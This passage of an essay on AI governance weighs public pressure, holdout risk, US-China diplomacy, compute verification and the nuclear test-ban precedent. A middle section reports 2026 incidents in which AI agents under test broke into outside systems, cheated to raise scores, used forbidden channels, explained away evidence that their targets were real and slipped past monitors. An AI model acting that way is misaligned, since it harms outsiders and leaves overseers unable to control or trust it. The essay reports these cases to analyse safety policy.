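OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that such pressure works. The company stopped valuable work without a court order or any agreement that its rivals would stop too. That counts against the strongest version of the view in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no developer can risk slowing down alone.

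However, the August pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI started its largest planned training run on August 28. A company may also pause briefly out of self-interest, because agents that attack outsiders expose it to lawsuits, and paying customers can't trust such agents. Holding back a profitable model for a year would be a much harder test.

An example with invented numbers shows why the distance to the nearest rival matters. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 20% chance of a scandal that would cost its developer $20 billion. Waiting three months for a better safeguard would remove that risk.

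expected loss avoided by waiting = 0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion

If a developer's nearest rival is a year behind, most customers will wait and a delay might cost $1 billion, so the developer does better by waiting. If the rival is a month behind, many customers will leave and the delay might cost $10 billion, so the developer does better by releasing the model. An angrier public could make the developer wait even with a rival that close, but only by raising the cost of a scandal above $50 billion.

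The Pentagon dispute showed how quickly a rival can undo one company's restraint. Anthropic's refusal lost it government business but won it customers, so its reputation had value. But the Pentagon had a replacement within hours, and Google signed its own contract two months later despite staff objections.

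## Whether a majority is enough when one developer can refuse

The fourth premise of the political route is that restraint covers everyone able to build the technology. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic shows why that matters. A holdout is an actor who could build the technology and doesn't join the others' restraint. How much harm one holdout can do depends on how the actors' separate efforts combine into an outcome.

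### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules by which individual efforts x₁ to xₙ can produce a shared result X:

sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest x

best shot: X = the largest x

Donations to a food bank add up, so one missing donor makes little difference. If each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. If several countries launch rockets to deflect an asteroid, one success saves everybody.

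Advanced AI involves all three rules. Campaigning for a law is roughly a sum. Research on safety methods is closer to a best shot, because every developer can copy a method that one of them publishes. Restraint follows the weakest link. If four of five developers hold back and the fifth builds a system that nobody can control, the whole world is exposed to it. The four might use their own AI to defend against that system, so their restraint isn't always wasted, but they can't count on the defense working.

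Hirshleifer found that weakest-link problems are easier to solve voluntarily than one might expect. A landowner does best by matching the height of his neighbours' walls, because building lower lowers the whole wall and building higher gains him nothing. Under the best-shot rule, by contrast, everyone is tempted to leave the work to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed both predictions experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

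This suggests that developers will spend too little on safety research that their rivals can copy. It would also give reason to expect restraint, except that a developer who builds when the others have stopped may gain the whole market, whereas a landowner with a low wall floods his own fields. Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, a book on international public goods, has chapters on all three kinds of effort and a separate one on mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do". Restraint deserves separate treatment because the party that breaks it often profits.

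### The chance of at least one holdout

Suppose n developers are able to build a dangerous system, and each has a probability p of going ahead within some period. If their decisions are independent, then:

chance of at least one holdout = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

All n developers must hold back. If each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ. With five developers and a p of 10%, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

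| Able developers | Each has a 10% chance of building | Each has a 2% chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

The result is the quantity b from the first section, the chance that somebody builds the system. Public commitment can lower b a good deal when there are few developers, since cutting p from 10% to 2% brings b down from 41% to 10%. With twenty developers, p would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring b down to 10%.

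Real developers' decisions are not independent, because developers influence one another and a shared norm makes them likely to hold back together or fail together. Suppose the norm has an 80% chance of holding and a 20% chance of collapsing, and each developer's p is 2.5% if it holds and 40% if it collapses. The average p is still 10%, but the chance of a holdout among five developers is 28%, down from 41% if decisions were independent, because the failures cluster in the cases where the norm collapses.

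A race makes matters worse by raising p. When p is 10%, each of the five developers faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will build. A developer that fears coming second may then decide to build first, which gives the others more reason to do the same. If p rises to 30%, the chance that at least one of the five will build is 83%.

### When every builder means well

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that the problem remains even if no builder is greedy and all of them care only about the common good. This matters for Gawdat's hope because good values would not be enough even if everyone had them.

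In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits. The other concludes in good faith that the benefits are greater and releases the particles, so the whole world gets a policy that only the most optimistic nation wanted.

In the model, each agent estimates the value of an initiative, with some random but unbiased error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, on a scale where the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will mistake the initiative for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The initiative goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is very accurate.

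The builders of frontier AI are probably a biased sample. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents may be unable to act only because they judged the initiative harmful and stopped preparing for it. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to found a company to build it. The bias remains even though several founders of AI companies consider the technology dangerous, because they decided it was better to build it themselves than to leave it to others.

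Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who face this situation become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence and reasoning, although people often still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. If the true values of initiatives are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but letting a law, an institution or a majority vote settle what they do.

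Public commitment could help with the last of these by supplying a norm that nobody builds such a system against the wishes of the majority. But this leaves open whose majority counts. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to act, though they grant that there are moral grounds for including everyone affected. The choice matters for AI because most Americans think development is too fast, whereas a majority of the companies developing it might disagree.

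The unilateralist's curse can also work against restraint. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the party most pessimistic about it decides whether it goes ahead, so one government that misjudges a treaty can block it. Likewise, if nobody has to stop until everyone agrees to stop, each potential holdout has a veto.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. The post adds that people already face heavy pressure to conform, with penalties ranging from lost promotions to prison. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and admit it is unclear whether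 their principle would have improved history.

The objection is a good reason to protect whistleblowers in AI companies, who also act alone. It is less persuasive when applied to releasing a dangerous system. If Ellsberg's leak had been a mistake, the country would have survived it, but a mistake about an uncontrollable AI might be permanent. The post itself says that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

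### The few whom good values don't reach

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies that would let a small number of people do enormous harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main illustration, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and cities would soon be destroyed even if nearly everyone were kind.

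The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

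Bostrom considers changing people's motives and concludes that it would do little against such a technology. If one attacker is enough, the residual has to shrink to zero. Halving it would lower the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any part of a range that spans three powers of ten, such as 10 to 10,000, when measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the residual then makes a difference only if the number falls within one particular factor of two:

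log 2 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.10

If the range spans six powers of ten, the result is 0.05.

In his view, a general defence would need much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. For technologies that individuals could use to kill millions, the policing would have to include constant surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings for suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

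Bostrom leaves open whether the world should build this system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government that fell under a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says these dangers could outweigh the benefits.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch, because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, so surveillance could raise or lower the total risk. Ćirković would rather map technologies in advance, so that people can recognise the catastrophic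 ones and avoid developing them.

Other critics question Bostrom's premises. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point has limited force against a technology that needs only one user. The second is more serious, because Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic but favours slowing the most dangerous research. A commenter on another essay there, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, defends Bostrom, arguing that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain inventions.

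For now, frontier AI is unlike the bomb made of glass and metal, because hardly anyone can train a frontier model. Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives when only a few states hold a dangerous power, and he thinks it could be very helpful if even some of them became more peaceable. Screening the people who work with a technology can also buy time while it still needs specialised equipment.

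### Few builders, in plain sight

The concentration of frontier AI development is the best defense of public commitment. Training a frontier model takes rare chips, a huge site and a great deal of money. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware.

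The sites are also hard to hide. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A power company would notice a customer of that size, and a satellite can photograph the buildings. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. Rules in those two countries could therefore cover most of the capacity without anyone having to monitor what people do at home.

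This concentration keeps n small in the holdout formula. It also lets a government stop an uncooperative developer by cutting off its chips or electricity.

However, n will grow if the same ability becomes cheaper to build. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of organisations could afford that. Governments could still see the largest sites, but smaller sites could also train dangerous systems.

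### How long the leaders' restraint would last

Other developers are not far behind the leaders. Some release open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had been about three months behind the best models overall, on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months.

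Those averages may no longer hold. In September 2026 the leading closed model scored 58 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's ability index, while Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported 46.3 for its best open model. The gap is substantial, but the scores don't convert directly into months.

Suppose the leaders are 12 months from a dangerous level of ability and stop today, while a follower three months behind continues at its current pace. The follower reaches that level in 15 months, so the leaders' restraint alone delays the danger by three months. The delay would be the same if the danger were five years away, because at a constant pace it always equals the follower's lag.

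The real delay may be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' publications and train their models on the leaders' outputs. If the follower moves at half speed once it has nobody to copy, it needs three months to catch up and another 24 to reach the danger, or 27 in total. The leaders' restraint then delays the danger by 15 months. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders. The average lag doesn't show this, because the leaders kept moving throughout the period it covers.

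Open models can also create holdouts among their users. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. Running a model takes far less equipment than training it, and users can retrain it cheaply, as researchers did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. If an open model were powerful enough to be dangerous in anyone's hands, Bostrom's residual would be a problem again, and developers would have to show restraint before releasing the model.

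### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have most of the computing power, so the fourth premise depends largely on whether both governments would accept limits. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November.

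The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Xi had also called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

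None of this limits what either country may build. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a report on the Romanian site Realitatea. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

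Opponents of a slowdown in each country can point to plenty of evidence that the other won't stop. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States had to beat China. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reports that in December Chinese AI experts also rejected a slowdown and argued for safety work alongside innovation.

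But the Chinese government was responding to a proposal from Amodei, who also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on AI technology exports to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A government that rejects a plan to keep it in second place might still accept equal limits. China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to monitor for AI that develops beyond human control. There is good evidence that neither country will stop alone, but very little about whether either would refuse a joint limit that it could verify.

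The answer depends on what each government wants most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values joint restraint at 10, racing while the other holds back at 8, a race between both at 4, and holding back alone at 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

10q > 8q + 4(1 − q), which means q > 2/3

A government with these preferences would hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would too, and race otherwise. The belief that "they won't stop" is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because it gives one side a reason to race, which in turn gives the other side a reason to race. But if racing against a restrained rival is worth 12, the government races whatever it believes about its rival. That is the prisoner's dilemma Gawdat described, and only an outside penalty or reward could change the government's choice.

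A public that fears losing control of AI more than it wants to win the race could move its government from the second set of preferences to the first. The surveys described earlier don't show that either the American or the Chinese public has those priorities. Even if both governments preferred joint restraint, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping its promise.

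## Whether committed developers can be safe without technical control

The fifth premise of the political route is that restraint or good intentions are enough without technical means. Suppose the first four premises hold, so that every developer is bound by the public's wish for safe AI and sincerely shares it. Developers who kept building would still need a way to tell which systems are dangerous and a way to make a finished system behave safely. Those who held back would need a way to prove their restraint to the others.

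### What good intentions leave undone

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, divides the task along similar lines in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three abilities. "Safety progress" is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it.

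In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime (safety progress), a flashlight to see it (risk evaluation) and the patience to stand still until the slime has melted (capability restraint).

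Public commitment to AI safety mainly helps by encouraging restraint in AI development. Carlsmith lists protests, boycotts, withdrawn investment and public wariness of AI products among the sources of restraint, alongside government enforcement and caution by developers themselves. He also describes a "backdrop capacity", which includes sound institutions, good public debate, and virtues such as prudence and compassion. The widespread good values that Gawdat hopes for are part of this capacity. They could make everything else easier, for example by helping rivals to cooperate, but their effect is indirect. The public can also pay for safety research and insist on tests, but it can't make the research succeed.

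An invented example shows how much depends on the flashlight. A developer who would never knowingly release a dangerous model has 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and no way to tell which. She can release all of them or none. Now suppose a test catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones:

models released = (10 − 8) + (90 − 9) = 83, of which 2 are dangerous

The developer's sincerity matters because a reckless developer might ignore the test. But she will still release two dangerous models in good faith unless she finds a better test or stops releasing models.

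### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, companies that had publicly committed to safety lost control of their AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

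Anthropic has found four incidents in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The earliest was in January 2026. Other AI companies have also disclosed incidents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns in the agents' behaviour. They cheated to get higher scores, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The attack did nothing for their scores because OpenAI's scoring program didn't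 make the check they were trying to get past.

Some agents recognised the problem and carried on. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then returned to its goal. The experiments on training data showed the same gap between knowing a value and acting on it.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had left the tests connected to the internet while the instructions said the models had no access. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness, by pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Researchers reran the model in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged more possible harm but behaved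 much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

More care would have prevented some of these failures. The answers in the last column of the table are inferences from the companies' accounts.

| What went wrong | Company | Would more care have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that should have been isolated were connected to the internet | Anthropic | Yes, since somebody could have checked the setup |
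| Staff saw early signs of trouble, but testing continued | OpenAI | Largely |
| Reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks | Anthropic | Partly, but more precise warnings would also have helped |
| Checks before release did not reveal misconduct this serious | Anthropic | Partly, but nobody yet knows how to build fully representative tests |
| Models explained away evidence that their targets were real | Anthropic | No, because researchers have found no single root cause |

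CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The early signs were fairly clear. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the test continued.

Anthropic had been trying to prevent this kind of behaviour. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February after a model showed signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. But it had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic chose that pace, so a company under less competitive pressure might have done better.

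Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible, to see what effect faulty tasks can have. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring, going much further than it had before that training. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that cheating in training contributed to the real incidents, though the company doesn't think it was the only cause.

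Anthropic was also slow to detect the attacks, and even the most committed developer can't stop an attack it doesn't know about. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest case Anthropic then knew of, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic found the January case in August, about seven months after it happened. It later searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

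There has been some technical progress since. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm real targets. However, one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

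These cases show that developers who intend to be safe also need a method for making their models safe. They don't isolate the effect of intention, since both companies had commercial reasons to hurry. The pauses that followed prevented further harm for a while, but the companies still had to find out why their models had behaved as they did. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

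### Why the Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

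The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public support. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to stay under control, but everyone affected should decide whether to accept the remaining risk and the change in how they live. If scientific consensus were enough, a small group of experts and companies could transform society against its wishes. Public support is not enough on its own either, because a hopeful or misinformed majority could approve a machine that nobody can control. The Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

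The Statement therefore rejects both the idea that public commitment can replace technical control and the idea that technical control makes public consent unnecessary. In the meantime, it relies on restraint, the part of the task for which public commitment is best suited.

Its brevity helped it attract a broad coalition but left open how many scientists make a consensus, who would measure public support, and whether the American public could consent on behalf of the Indian public. There is also a practical difficulty, because scientists learn what makes AI safe partly by building and testing it. Carlsmith, in a later essay on restraint, regards this as one of the trickiest problems for any ban. A rule that stops nearly all AI development could also stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for, but exempting this research would let developers continue other work by calling it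 safety research.

### Proving restraint to a rival

Restraint also has to be visible, because a government's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Winning the race lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is racing too, but racing raises it by 40 points if the rival is holding back. Even if two governments had identical values, each would need evidence of what the other was doing.

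Statements of intent provide very little evidence of what a developer is doing. Dario Amodei called for slower development in a September 2026 essay, while METR was examining Anthropic's internal data with the company's permission. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, since he was asking the whole industry to slow down, but readers couldn't have learned Anthropic's actual pace from his essay.

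Anthropic had also redacted details from METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made the work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. The same conflict between outside checking and secrecy would arise under a treaty, because a developer would be especially reluctant to show its methods to a rival's inspectors.

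Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on research, because computing needs chips and electricity. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching that threshold in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 45 megawatts, nearly as much as 40,000 American homes. A site that large is hard to hide, and a government can compare the chips it finds with the sales of the few companies that make advanced chips. But if the developer divides the run among ten sites, each draws only 4.5 megawatts and looks like an ordinary data centre.

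Even at a site they know about, outsiders can't tell from the buildings or the electricity bill whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the owner would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the records. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, the chance of catching it by inspecting 300 of them would be:

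1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and that no owner can tamper with the snapshots, but either assumption could be wrong. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper estimate would be enough for several runs of the size calculated above. A government that has the chips can also take them apart and look for ways to defeat their security.

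| What inspectors want to know | Can they check it now? |
|---|---|
| Whether a country has very large AI data centres | Yes, mostly from outside |
| How many advanced chips manufacturers have sold | Largely, but resale and smuggling are harder to trace |
| What the chips at a known site are computing | Not reliably without the owner's cooperation |
| Whether small sites are training a model together | Poorly |
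| Whether researchers have found a way to train with fewer chips | No |

A limit on computing power would also become less effective as training methods improved. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI's researchers estimated, the limit would have to halve about every eight months to keep a given ability out of reach. Verification could therefore reveal a large, hurried violation today, but it would be much less useful against a developer willing to wait.

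Carlsmith mentions an unusual alternative, in which countries cooperate to build data centres that are easy to attack if the agreement breaks down. Each side would then need less trust in the other's promises, but it would have to accept that a rival could destroy its expensive data centres.

### The case against relying on technical control

Many critics of alignment research think that even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, the most important questions would still be open, starting with who the operator is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished the technical question of how to give a system values from the normative question of which values to give it. Better engineering doesn't settle a disagreement between a company's customers and the workers it replaces.

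Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one, so a model asked to write one has no way to detect whether it is helping a criminal. Protection has to come from outside the model, for example from email filters. This argument is persuasive for misuse by people, but it applies less well to the Hugging Face attack, where no human wanted the agents to do what they did. Even there, better isolation would have stopped the agents.

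The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that whether a product such as ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether society benefits from the unaccountable power of the company behind it. On this view, a company that makes its models more obedient mainly increases its own power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would not need them, and the mass movements that Chenoweth studied would lose one of their main sources of strength. Technical control would make this worse, because such a leader needs AI systems that reliably follow orders.

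People could also lose influence without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues point out that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. If AI takes over most of that work, institutions may have less reason to serve people, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

Critics can also point to safeguards that developers have but don't use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Both companies had deliberately tested their models with weaker safeguards to measure what the models could do. That purpose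 is reasonable, but the tests put people outside the companies at risk without their permission.

Technical researchers can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a system nobody can control serves no one's values, including those of a fair and democratic public. Some remedies for bad controllers are also technical. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make systems refuse to help with a coup and auditors to search models for hidden loyalties. Both require ways to shape and inspect models, which alignment researchers study. Restraint can also concentrate power. Carlsmith's main worry about international limits is that a body strong enough to stop everybody else from building advanced AI might end up controlling it.

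The reply is weaker as a defence of how researchers divide their effort. If good methods already go unused, another method may achieve less than a law that makes developers use the existing ones. Some technical researchers would go further. According to a January 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought humanity should not even attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They would halt development and find ways to make people more intelligent before anyone tried again. Carlsmith supports considerable effort on restraint but thinks abandoning technical work would be a mistake, even if alignment proves difficult. His position fits the incidents better, because the newer Claude models behaved less badly than Mythos 5 and researchers could measure the difference. But if a much more powerful system still took the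 harmful action 30% of the time, there might be no chance to correct it afterwards.

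## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

People have campaigned against nuclear technology since the 1950s, starting with nuclear testing. There is therefore a long record of what public commitment can do about a dangerous technology that few can build.

### Fallout and the test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive dust, called fallout, which winds can carry around the world. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body and passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, and more people began to protest, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

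Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis measured how much strontium-90 from nuclear tests reached children. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* describes how dentists, doctors, librarians and school officials helped them collect 300,000 baby teeth between 1958 and 1970. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born there in 1950. Eric Reiss, a local physician, presented the results to the US Senate in support of a test ban. St. Louis is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site, so parents elsewhere had reason to think their own children were exposed too.

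On 5 August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, the History News Network reports.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the three countries moved their tests underground. Of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, about three-quarters have been underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty also weakened the campaign that had helped produce it. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* says that popular pressure to end testing declined once people no longer worried about fallout.

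Governments had other reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened leaders on both sides. Both sides had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and they hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Letters to Congress at first ran heavily against the treaty, and some of the pressure for it came from President John F. Kennedy, who helped to organise a citizens' committee to campaign for it. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19.

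The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely banned only the nuclear tests that countries could detect from abroad. An atmospheric explosion scatters debris that another country's aircraft can collect, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. An underground explosion may leave only a tremor, and in 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two countries gave up on a complete ban and left underground tests legal.

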